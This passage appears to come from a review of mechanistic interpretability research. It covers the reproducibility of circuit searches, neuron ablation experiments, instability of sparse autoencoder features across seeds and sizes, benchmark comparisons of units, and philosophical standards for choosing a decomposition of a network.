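The missing 52.3% of specifications also matter because they were spread unevenly across metrics. Almost none of the specifications using comprehensiveness, which measures how much performance drops without the circuit, were lost, but 77.9% of those using sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit performs alone, were. As a result, comprehensiveness accounts for over half of the remaining circuits, and a circuit can score well on it without being able to do the task by itself.

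### Different circuits for rare and common words

Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the inputs and kept the settings fixed for each model. In their main task, which is copying, the model reads five words, a sixth, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and should then predict the sixth. The rule is the same for any words, so they could make four datasets that differ in how often their words appear in the model's training text, and a fifth that mixes frequencies. They ran ACDC on three samples from each dataset in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

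Word frequency has a small effect on which edges ACDC selects. In the largest model, the circuits for rarer words were larger, and circuits for words of different frequency overlapped by only 36.6% on average. But circuits from different samples of the same frequency overlapped by only 38.5%. Most of the variation would therefore be there even without a difference in frequency, so the low overlap is weak evidence that the models process rare and common words differently.

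To test whether the differences affect what the circuits do, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges shared by the circuits for all five datasets, then added the edges that appeared for only one dataset. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the dataset the edges came from and by 73.3 points on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by 1 point. Edges that ACDC selects only for rare words are thus almost as useful for common ones. Across the five models, the gain on the other datasets was 81% to 97% of the gain on the original one.

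The researchers also ran a test that didn't depend on the circuits. They patched the residual stream at the last position from one prompt into another, to see whether the model would give the first prompt's answer. In the four larger models this worked at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts contained words of similar frequency. They call the result "phantom specialization" because the circuits look specialised but don't behave that way.

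A test that finds no difference between mechanisms is convincing only if it could have detected one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules, chosen by the first token of the prompt. Under one rule, the model has to copy a token from the prompt, and under the other it has to give the answer it has memorised for the final token. In six models, ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not memory, and ablating the MLPs did the reverse. The circuits for the two rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for repeated searches under the same rule, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit under the other. The method can therefore detect different mechanisms, at least when the difference is this large.

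A smaller study of verb agreement gave similar results. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The curtains near the scaffold". Edges specific to one frequency again helped almost as much with the other frequencies.

The evidence is weaker in a few places. On copying, the added edges kept an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points on their own dataset. This advantage disappeared when Bayat Makou and colleagues used zero ablation, but zero ablation also left the larger models almost unable to do the task, so there was little left to measure. Whole circuits also transferred unequally in the largest model, where the circuits for rarer words were right 92.1% of the time on more common words, but the circuits for more common words were right only 71.7% of the time on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to the smaller size of the circuits for common words. They claim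 only that there is no reliable evidence of different computations, and they didn't test whether the models use the same edges at different positions in the text.

### Keeping a node or keeping an edge

Bayat Makou and colleagues also show how much a circuit's measured performance depends on the evaluation method. Suppose head A sends its output to heads B and C, each of which adds 2 to the right answer's score only if it receives that output. A search selects the edge from A to B but not the one from A to C. An edge-level evaluation keeps only the selected edge and gives a score of 2. A node-level evaluation keeps everything A sends, because A is in the circuit, and gives a score of 4. The circuit then seems to explain all of the model's performance, although half of that performance depends on an edge the search left out.

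The two evaluations gave different results on the edges shared by the circuits for all five datasets. In the largest model, these edges alone gave an accuracy of about 12%, and keeping all the outgoing edges of the same nodes raised it by 85 percentage points. In the smallest model, the difference was 22 points. These figures cover only the shared edges, and the gap might be smaller for complete circuits.

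Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend edge-level evaluation as the main test. This makes sense for a claim about how components are connected, since a node-level test can't show that the selected connections are the right ones. A node-level test is fair if the claim is only that certain heads are enough for the task. But it would be misleading to draw a diagram with a few connections between the heads and support it with a score measured with many other connections included.

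### Are different circuits interchangeable?

The study of indirect objects and the study of copying both found that repeated searches select different edges. Their interpretations of this seem to differ. Mahale concludes that the circuits do different things, but Bayat Makou and colleagues find no good evidence that they do.

| | Indirect objects | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-2 small | Five Pythia models |
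| What varied | Settings of the analysis | Words in the prompts |
| Search method | Gradient-based | Mainly ACDC |
| Size of circuits | 10 to 10,000 edges in the same model | Similar within each model |
| Accuracy of circuits | About 51% to 95%, depending on size | About 80% to 98% in the four larger models |
| Main test of function | Whether two circuits are right on the same examples | Whether edges found on some inputs help with others |

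Much of the disagreement comes from the test of function. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found low kappa for their circuits. It was near zero for circuits from the same dataset and between 0.15 and 0.27 for circuits from different datasets, even though the circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples in the four larger models. Circuits with the same mechanism probably make different mistakes. Otherwise, the near-zero kappa within a dataset would mean that a model uses different mechanisms for two random samples of the same kind of word. When circuits are right on most examples, kappa depends on the few they get wrong, and small differences in which edges are missing may determine which examples those are. The low kappa for indirect objects is therefore weak evidence that the circuits work differently.

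It isn't evidence that they work in the same way either. A third of the circuits for indirect objects have only 10 edges, and accuracy at the smallest sizes was about 51%, which is no better than guessing if a circuit counts as right whenever it ranks the correct name above the other one. Such a circuit doesn't do the task, so there is no mechanism to compare. The copying circuits in the four larger models kept at least 80% of their model's accuracy, so asking whether they do the same thing is more meaningful.

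The search method may have contributed to this difference. When Bayat Makou and colleagues used EAP-IG to find copying circuits of the same size as ACDC's, the EAP-IG circuits recovered 2% to 15% of the larger models' accuracy, while ACDC's recovered 79% to 99%. Edges that score well individually don't necessarily form a working circuit together. EAP-IG did better than other methods on a public benchmark, so it may be particularly unsuited to this copying task. Although its circuits performed badly, they didn't seem specialised, since they were never more than 4.6 points better on their own dataset than on the others.

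Unlike changing the words in a copying task, changing the settings may also change what a circuit is supposed to explain. If the comparison prompt contains the same names in a different order, the search finds edges that carry information about order. If it contains unrelated names, the search can also find edges that carry information about which names appeared. Two analysts who use different kinds of comparison prompt could both be right about the model, because they have asked different questions. They would be wrong only if they presented their circuits as *the* circuit for indirect objects.

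Copying is also a simpler behaviour than identifying indirect objects. Much of it depends on previous token heads and induction heads, which are only two of the seven classes of heads in the account of indirect objects. An analysis of indirect objects therefore has more ways to select part of the mechanism. Neither study can separate the effect of the task from the effects of the method. To make progress, one could take indirect object circuits of similar size and high accuracy that were found under different settings, and test whether the edges unique to each circuit also help under the other settings.

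Until someone does this, the two studies support different conclusions depending on whether the circuits come from the same settings. If two circuits for the same task come from the same method and settings, different edges are not a good reason to think that the model has two mechanisms. If they come from different settings, a researcher would need to test whether they describe the same mechanism.

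### Removing a neuron or replacing its value

Both studies searched for circuits among thousands of edges, but researchers can test every subset of a small enough group of units. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, did this for groups of 12 neurons, which have 4,096 subsets each. The idea came from a demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company. The language model Qwen3-32B answers "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*, but it answers "Simba" after researchers remove a group of 18 neurons. Removing 18 random neurons has little effect, which shows that the group matters, but not whether the model needs all 18 neurons or whether others could have had the same effect.

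Yavuz began with a smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, and ten two-choice questions about capital cities. Zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons also reduced the preference by 24% on ten new questions. By the usual standards, this looks like good evidence that the neurons help the model recall capitals.

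But replacing the neurons' activations with those from *other* questions about capitals changed almost nothing. Their activations were nearly constant across questions, with a typical value of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12. Setting such a neuron to zero removes a signal the model relies on for every question, while inserting its value from another question keeps that signal. Zero ablation correctly showed that the model needs these neurons, but inferring that they store anything about Paris would have been a mistake. A comparison with random neurons would not have revealed it.

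In a second experiment, the form of ablation mattered less. Yavuz wrote 20 questions that require two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer "Scar", a model first has to identify Simba. For each question a model could answer, Yavuz patched 12 neurons with their activations on the question for the first step alone, whose answer is "Simba". In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while patching random neurons never did. For another selected group of neurons in one of these models, setting their values to zero had a similar effect to replacing them with values from a different question.

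However, the patched neurons were not specific to the intermediate answer. Patching in their activations from an unrelated two-step question also reduced the preference for the right answer, by a median of 85% to 92%. Part of the effect therefore comes from disrupting the right answer rather than supplying "Simba".

Changing the answer rarely required the whole group of neurons. Four or fewer were enough in 21 of the 28 successful cases, and in 17 of the 28, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. Such separate subsets were more common when the model was less confident to begin with. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer led by less than 4 points, but in only 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Simple arithmetic can explain a pattern like this. If each of 12 neurons reduces the lead by 1 point and the lead is just under 2, any two neurons are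 enough, and the group contains six separate pairs. If the lead is just under 8, it takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight must overlap. A group of neurons can therefore appear to be the only one that matters just because the model was confident.

Yavuz chose the 4-point cut-off after looking at some of the results, and used few questions. The experiments changed activations only at the last position in the text. The 12 neurons in each group all seemed to matter individually, so the tests could miss neurons that matter only in combination, and a subset that is minimal within the group may not be minimal for the model.

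## How the choice of features changes what is found

Researchers who study the same language model work with the same heads, edges and neurons, but they may work with different features. Features come from a separately trained autoencoder, and two autoencoders trained on the same activations can produce different dictionaries.

Different dictionaries don't always lead to different conclusions. Suppose two researchers want to know why a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". They may use different units and both find that the model represents the subject as plural. Or one may find a single feature for plural nouns while the other finds separate features for plural tools and plural animals, so the second account is more detailed. The findings are compatible in both cases, but they would contradict each other if one researcher reported that a layer carries information about grammatical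 number and the other reported that it doesn't.

### Splitting and merging

Base64 is a way of writing any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) retell an example from Bricken and colleagues, who found one feature for base64 text in a small dictionary. In a larger dictionary, three features replaced it, one for letters, one for digits and one for passages that encode ordinary text. Researchers call this feature splitting. The two dictionaries give compatible accounts of the same thing, one coarser and one finer.

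A larger dictionary can also merge properties that the network keeps apart. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes separately. A dictionary of six features could describe a blue square with one feature for blue and one for square. A dictionary of nine features could have one for each combination. As in the two-neuron network, the sparsity penalty is lower for one combined feature than for two separate ones, so training favours the nine features.

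Someone using the larger dictionary might conclude that the network does not represent blue as such, which would contradict the six-feature account. The contradiction comes from assuming that a property is absent from the network if no single feature stands for it.

### Moving features between dictionaries

Some researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would be canonical, which Leask and colleagues define as having features that are unique, complete and impossible to divide further. They tested for completeness by comparing eight dictionaries for the residual stream of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

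A method called stitching adds a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary probably already covered that information. For example, if the smaller dictionary correctly reconstructs a value of 3 along some direction, adding a feature that also contributes 3 raises the total to 6 and increases the error.

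Trying every combination of features would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted the larger dictionary's features by their cosine similarity to those in the smaller one. Cosine similarity is 1 for two features with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. In GPT-2 small, features with a similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary tended to reduce the error when added, and the researchers called these novel. They swapped in the other features in groups, removing the similar features from the smaller dictionary. Through these two kinds of step, they could gradually turn a dictionary of 768 features into one of 12,288, and both kinds reduced the error on average.

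Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of them is active on the phrase "make sure", and the nearest features in the smaller dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3 to it. On text where this feature is active, the smaller dictionary's error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, twice the increase in the larger dictionary's error. The smaller dictionary therefore misses something here rather than just describing it more coarsely. How many features count as novel depends on the similarity threshold, which the researchers chose after exploring the data and set at 0.4 for Gemma.

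### Dividing a feature into smaller ones

To test whether features can be divided, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. This meta-autoencoder had 2,304 features and described each original direction with about four of them. For instance, the feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E.

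A language model, GPT-4o-mini, then read descriptions of the smaller parts and chose which of five original features the parts came from. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary dictionary of similar size, which suggests that many features in a large dictionary are combinations of features in a smaller one.

However, the meta autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variance in the feature directions. The other 45% could contain what is specific to each feature. The experiment shows that a feature that looks like a single item in one dictionary can be divided into interpretable parts in another. But it examined only the dictionary, so it doesn't show that the network builds its representation of Einstein from these parts. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they studied only two models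 and didn't test very large dictionaries. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

Braun and colleagues cite the lack of canonical features as one reason to decompose parameters instead. But this doesn't remove the problem, since several parameter decompositions of the two-neuron network also met their requirements.

### Different features from the same data

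Even dictionaries of the same size can differ. An autoencoder starts with random parameters, which are determined by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features on an MLP in Pythia-160M. They used the same eight billion tokens in the same order for both, changing only the seed.

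The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose matched the features of the two dictionaries one-to-one, choosing the pairing with the highest average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by the direction it reads and matching by the direction it writes gave the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared, and only 30% for Meta's Llama 3 8B, where the dictionaries had about 131,000 features. When they trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight.

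Some of the unmatched features are interpretable. One is active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in a test of how well it predicts where the feature is active. The feature paired with it had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to characters embedded in longer words. Shared features had higher scores on average, but any one dictionary leaves out some interpretable features that another would include.

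Two researchers could present different lists of features for the same MLP. The lists would conflict only if each researcher claimed that theirs was complete. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide the activations but should not be read as a list of the features the model truly uses.

An earlier paper, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), reported that training was robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose point out that previous studies with high overlap used smaller dictionaries and a different type of autoencoder. In their own experiments, overlap fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. It was also higher for autoencoders that use ReLU with a sparsity penalty than for TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k largest feature amounts for each input instead of using a penalty. *Diminishing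 Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also notes that similar functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

### Comparing spaces instead of single features

The most detailed reply to this result comes from Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For every feature in one dictionary, they calculated

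p = (number of other dictionaries with a similar feature) / 95,

again with 0.7 as the threshold for similarity. The average was about 0.75. They called a feature stable if p was at least 0.95, which held for 52% of features, and unstable if p was at most 0.05, which held for 10%. Their average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the two studies used different models, dictionary sizes and parts of the network, and Paulo and Belrose also required a match in the direction that a feature reads.

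Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features. To allow for this, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, but removing the stable features still did much more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. An explanation that relies on the features with the largest effects is therefore more likely to hold when the seed changes than the overall overlap suggests. The two groups also responded to different kinds of text. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones, while stable features more often responded to phrases and grammatical constructions.

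The unstable features may also have something in common across seeds. A subspace contains every combination of a given set of directions, as a plane contains every combination of two of its directions. Suppose that one autoencoder learns the directions

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1),

while another learns

(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3).

The highest cosine similarity between directions in the two dictionaries is 0.67, so no feature has a match at the usual threshold. But both dictionaries span the same three-dimensional space. The activation (3, 3, 0) has coefficients of 3, 3 and 0 in the first dictionary and 4, 1 and 1 in the second.

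The choice of dictionary changes the effect of ablating single features, but not the effect of ablating the whole space. Removing the most active feature in the second dictionary leaves (1/3, 1/3, 4/3), which no single removal in the first dictionary would produce. Removing all three features, and so the whole space, leaves (0, 0, 0) with either dictionary.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The main directions of the space occupied by one dictionary's unstable features also approximated the unstable features in other dictionaries well. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their directions in one dictionary worked almost as well on another.

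They also built artificial data in which the true features were known. Eighty pointed in general directions in a 32-dimensional space, and another 20 lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly whatever the seed, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the true ones poorly. An unstable feature can therefore reflect real properties that the autoencoder cannot tell apart. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) similarly argues that if a property takes up several dimensions, many sets of features can describe it equally well.

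For some features, the instability seems to lie in the level at which researchers compare them rather than in the features themselves. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite this result as a case where an explanation may hold at a higher level while the components below it change. They recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis that later evidence can overturn.

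The shared space is only a partial answer, though. By one measure of effective dimension, GPT-2's unstable features take up 59% to 65% of the dimensions available, compared with about 80% for stable ones. We learn little about what the network does from identifying a space that large. The evidence for it is also mainly geometric, and researchers would still have to find out what information the space carries and how later layers use it. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

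More training data did not eliminate unstable features, whose share levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens. The type of autoencoder made a bigger difference. The table compares types using dictionaries of equal size with about the same number of active features.

| Type of autoencoder | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
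| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The ReLU autoencoder is the most stable but gives the least accurate reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues avoided this trade-off by pooling features from several autoencoders, keeping those most likely to reappear, and training the resulting dictionary a little more. It reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary.

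A stable feature can still be wrong, however. When the penalty is lower for one feature than for the several that the network uses, as with blue squares, every seed may lead to the same wrong feature. Checking stability is more useful for detecting features that have little to do with what the network has learned. In autoencoders trained on a version of GPT-2 with random parameters, hardly any features were stable, even though automatic descriptions of the features could still get high scores.

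### The geometry built into an autoencoder

The type of autoencoder affects stability and may also affect which properties are found. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that each type assumes properties are arranged in a certain way in activation space, and tends to miss those arranged differently.

Suppose a network represents small, medium and large as positions 1, 2 and 3 along one direction. A ReLU feature's activation at position s is ReLU(ws + b), where w and b are parameters. The value of ws + b at 2 is the average of its values at 1 and 3, so if it is positive at 2, it is also positive at 1 or 3. A ReLU feature therefore can't be active only for medium. JumpReLU features, which switch on above a learned threshold, have the same limitation.

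Whether a TopK feature is active depends on how strongly the other features activate, so the region where it is active can have a more complicated shape. TopK features are best at separating properties that differ in angle. But TopK uses the same number of features for every input, so it can't use more of them for a property that takes up more dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues tested both limitations on artificial clusters of points, where each cluster stood for one property. They scored features by F1, which is 1 if a feature is active on all the points in a cluster and no others. ReLU and JumpReLU features reached 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but never more than 0.5 for a cluster that no straight line could separate. In another experiment, with five clusters of between 6 and 126 dimensions, TopK could explain 80% of the variance in a cluster only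 when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions, while the other types adjusted how many features they used.

They also designed an autoencoder called SpaDE, in which each feature has a prototype, a point in the space of activations. A feature's value depends on how close the input is to its prototype compared with the others, and the values always add up to 1. With prototypes at 1, 2 and 3 and a suitable setting, an input at 2.1 activates only the middle feature. SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 for both kinds of cluster. On a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, its best features matched parts of speech perfectly, and on an image model it scored highest of the four types on all ten image classes.

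These tests measure how well single features match categories the researchers chose, and don't show that the networks use those categories in the same form. A ReLU dictionary may also contain the missing information in a less convenient form. In the example with sizes, one feature could be active above 1.5 and another above 2.5, so an input is medium if only the first is active. Two researchers, one using a ReLU dictionary and the other a SpaDE dictionary, could then agree that the network represents size. They would contradict each other if the first concluded from the lack of a feature for medium that the network doesn't distinguish medium inputs.

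SpaDE makes its own assumption, that distance separates properties. If it is too sparse, it can split one property into several special cases, as it did with one of the artificial clusters. Hindupur and colleagues don't present it as the best autoencoder for every purpose, and they studied only mutually exclusive properties.

### Neurons, features and learned directions on the same tasks

Most of these studies compare dictionaries with each other. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, instead compares several kinds of unit by how well they locate the same high-level variables.

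One variable is the carry in two-digit addition, which is 1 in 17 + 25 and 0 in 30 + 47. If some units represent the carry, inserting their activations from 30 + 47 into the run on 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 32. Other variables include the continent of a city and the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question.

Mueller and colleagues used distributed alignment search to learn directions for each variable. The other three kinds of unit were individual activation dimensions (which they call neurons even in the residual stream), the features of public sparse autoencoders, and principal components, which are the directions along which activations vary most. For these, they learned which units to swap. The table gives interchange intervention accuracy averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

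| Units swapped | Continent of a city (Gemma 2) | Position of the answer (Gemma 2) | Carry (Llama 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned directions | 75% (85%) | 77% (93%) | 54% (65%) |
| Individual dimensions | 66% (71%) | 63% (84%) | 47% (58%) |
| Principal components | 63% (70%) | 52% (81%) | 37% (56%) |
| Autoencoder features | 64% (72%) | 51% (65%) | 38% (55%) |
| The whole vector | 48% (62%) | 44% (77%) | 35% (45%) |

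Learned directions did best on most tasks, and autoencoder features were generally no better than individual dimensions. This is surprising because superposition was expected to make individual dimensions poor units of analysis. One possible explanation is that a large enough set of dimensions can contain a variable even if no single dimension represents it. So a set that works in an intervention may still be hard to interpret one dimension at a time.

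Whether the units lead to the same conclusion depends on the variable. For the carry, they broadly agree, with at most faint evidence of the variable in Llama 3.1 and results no better than chance in Gemma 2. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not use such a variable, or may store it nonlinearly. For the position of the answer, the choice of units could reverse the conclusion. A researcher who required 80% accuracy in the best layer would accept the variable when using learned directions, individual dimensions or principal components, but reject it when using autoencoder features.

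In another case from the benchmark, Mueller and colleagues tried to separate the two signals carried by the four S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small: where the subject "John" first occurred and which name it was. When they assigned the signals to whole heads, the best assignment gave the position to three heads and the name to the fourth. Directions within the heads predicted the effects of interventions more accurately than whole heads did. Both divisions support the claim that the model carries two separable signals, but the directions locate them more precisely.

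Supporters of autoencoders could object that learned directions have an unfair advantage, because the search knows which variable it is looking for. Mueller and colleagues agree that the directions' success is therefore unsurprising, and treat it as an upper standard for the other methods. This advantage doesn't explain the comparison with individual dimensions, since the researchers chose those and the autoencoder features with the same kind of supervision. A better defence is that the test covers only variables already proposed, whereas people often use autoencoders to look for new ones. The public autoencoders also may not have been the best for these tasks, and Mueller and colleagues didn't search thoroughly for the best settings of any method.

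Later entries improved on some of these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods that add nonlinear functions to distributed alignment search. In Llama 3.1, they raised the average accuracy for a city's continent from 75% to about 84%, and for its country from 58% to 70%. The simpler method did about as well as the more flexible one, but it did not help with the carry, where its accuracy was 53%, compared with 54% for the ordinary search.

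These gains could mean that linear directions were too restrictive, or that the more flexible methods learned to compute the variable themselves, as the nonlinear maps did in untrained models. Arad and colleagues raise the second possibility and call for further checks. The more flexible method uses its additional layers only during training, which may reduce the risk. Running both methods on the same models with random parameters would be a useful check.

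## Proposed standards for choosing a decomposition

A dictionary that locates known variables poorly in the *MIB* benchmark may do well by another standard, such as how briefly it describes the activations. Researchers and philosophers have proposed several broader standards, and they disagree about whether a network has a correct decomposition at all.

### Joints set by generalisation

Sharkey and colleagues describe the aim as carving a network "at its joints", an old metaphor that compares classifying things well to cutting up an animal where its bones meet. They think the joints depend on what enables the network to generalise to inputs that were not in its training data. This is a form of realism, because it holds that the joints exist whether or not anyone finds them useful.

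The best argument for realism is that a network that generalises must be doing something definite. If it answers correctly on new inputs, it can't simply have memorised the answers, so some mechanism in it must produce them. A decomposition that misdescribes this mechanism should eventually make a false prediction, as Olah's transcoder did for lists close to the one it had a special feature for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, so there is a definite answer to how well an explanation fits a model.

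Realists also need a method that doesn't impose its own divisions on the network. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that parameter decomposition assumes less about the form of the computation than other popular methods do, because it stays within the model's original architecture. But it still assumes that each piece has rank one and that few pieces matter on any given input, and these assumptions partly determine how it divides the network.

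More seriously, nobody has a theory of generalisation that specifies the joints, as Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge. Without one, realists have to rely on experiments, which may not single out a decomposition. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two ways this can happen. In underspecification, many explanations fit the data, and researchers can narrow them down by restricting the kinds they accept. In overdetermination, the network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour alone, and researchers need more targeted interventions to find them.

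Overdetermination is compatible with realism. If a network has two mechanisms for the same job, as a body has two kidneys, the correct decomposition includes both. Underspecification is a threat to realism if no experiment could ever decide between the competing decompositions. For example, the three-unit network passed the tests for both orders of addition, but a realist can reply that it does the two additions in one step and so has no joint between them. That reply seems right to me, but it makes realism a more modest claim, because a network may then have fewer joints than our explanations of it have steps.

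### Decompositions for different purposes

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) rejects the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real level. Which level matters most depends largely on the researcher's goal. Someone who wants to control a model's outputs may need different units from someone who wants to detect deception.

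On this view, feature splitting may not be a problem, though researchers often take it as a sign that they haven't yet found the right dictionary. If the dictionaries differ only in how finely they describe the same thing, as with base64 text, there is no single right one. Williams and colleagues would judge each dictionary by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

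The comparison with biology works best for decompositions that nest. Organs consist of cells, so an anatomist and a cell biologist can both be right, and a realist can accept both accounts. Some decompositions of a network cut across each other instead, as the six-feature and nine-feature dictionaries for coloured shapes do. Williams and colleagues also allow for cross-cutting models, but the existence of levels in biology doesn't show that any two such models are equally good.

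Pluralism would be empty if pluralists could never call a decomposition wrong, but they can once someone has stated a purpose. In the two-neuron network, neurons were the right units for one purpose and the wrong ones for another. However, a researcher who concluded from the ablations that x2 affects the output would be mistaken whatever their purpose. They would still be mistaken if functions depend on the researcher's perspective, because a perspective determines which experiments are relevant but not their results.

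In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to state the exact quantity a claim is about, the interventions that would measure it, and the set of explanations that the evidence can't distinguish. Suppose someone claims to have located a model's mechanism for refusing harmful requests. A probe that predicts refusals from a layer's activations shows that refusal is decodable there. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, intervening there works under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that this is *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the intervention will work on new kinds of harmful request.

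The data also limit which units a method can separate. Joshi and colleagues give the example of texts in which sentiment and topic always change together. A method that learns from such changes can't recover sentiment and topic as separate units, even if the model represents them separately. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet.

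*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also takes a pragmatic view of explanation, but recommends, as a minimum, repeating any analysis on a randomised copy of the network. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics seemed to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. In a similar test, BERT, an older language model, was given random parameters and then 300 sentences from film reviews, and a probe could still predict to some extent whether a review was positive. A pluralist can reject a decomposition that does equally well on the trained network and the randomised copy, because it reveals nothing about what the network learned.

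Pluralism doesn't help with choosing the purpose. A company that has to document its model for a regulator needs claims that a second analyst would also reach, while an engineer repairing the model may not need that agreement. If the purpose is easy to meet, many decompositions will meet it.

### Treating the unit as a hypothesis

A researcher can also start with any reasonable unit and let later experiments correct the choice. Hu and colleagues set out five principles for doing this, along with a general warning to check how much each result depends on the method of measurement:

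1. Treat the unit as a hypothesis, and compare it with units at adjacent levels.
2. Check whether the network uses the information a unit carries.
3. Find out what the unit does, as well as whether it matters.
4. Find out how the units depend on one another.
5. Look for what stays the same under different conditions, and reconsider the unit in the light of it.

Several examples come from neuroscience. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode information about a task from a population of neurons after leaving out the neurons that individually responded to it, so single neurons weren't the only unit worth studying. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing one brain region immediately stops the birds from singing, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover. Silencing a brain region or ablating an attention head also disrupts whatever depends on it, so the immediate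 effect is a poor guide to what the region or head itself does.

An experiment on mice shows how the fourth principle can change the choice of unit. Each half of a mouse's brain has a region whose activity predicts the mouse's next movement. When researchers briefly silenced this region on one side, its activity soon returned to normal, but when they silenced both sides, the activity hadn't recovered by the end of the waiting period. Each side can apparently restore the other, so an explanation of how the activity recovers from a disturbance has to treat the two as a coupled pair.

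An advantage of this approach is that nobody needs to know the right unit in advance. Its weakness is that searching for what stays the same favours more abstract descriptions, which generally vary less. The input-output rule varies least, since it is the same for every network that performs the task. The requirement to explain a precisely specified phenomenon partly prevents this, because a rule about outputs can't explain why ablating a particular head causes a particular mistake. Constancy can also mislead at lower levels, because every training run of an autoencoder may merge the same two properties. Hu and colleagues accept that the procedure may end with several levels that each capture part of the mechanism. They provide a way to improve a choice of unit but don't give a rule for when to stop.

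### Simplicity and other explanatory virtues

If two explanations pass the same tests, scientists often prefer the simpler one. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) try to make such preferences precise. They start from the dispute about how small networks combine permutations, which researchers had no agreed way to settle. They define an explanatory virtue as a property that makes an explanation more likely to be true, and they define most of their virtues mathematically.

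One virtue is co-explanation, which measures how well an explanation E connects several observations x₁, x₂ and so on:

co-explanation = log( P(x₁, x₂, … | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × P(x₂ | E) × …) ).

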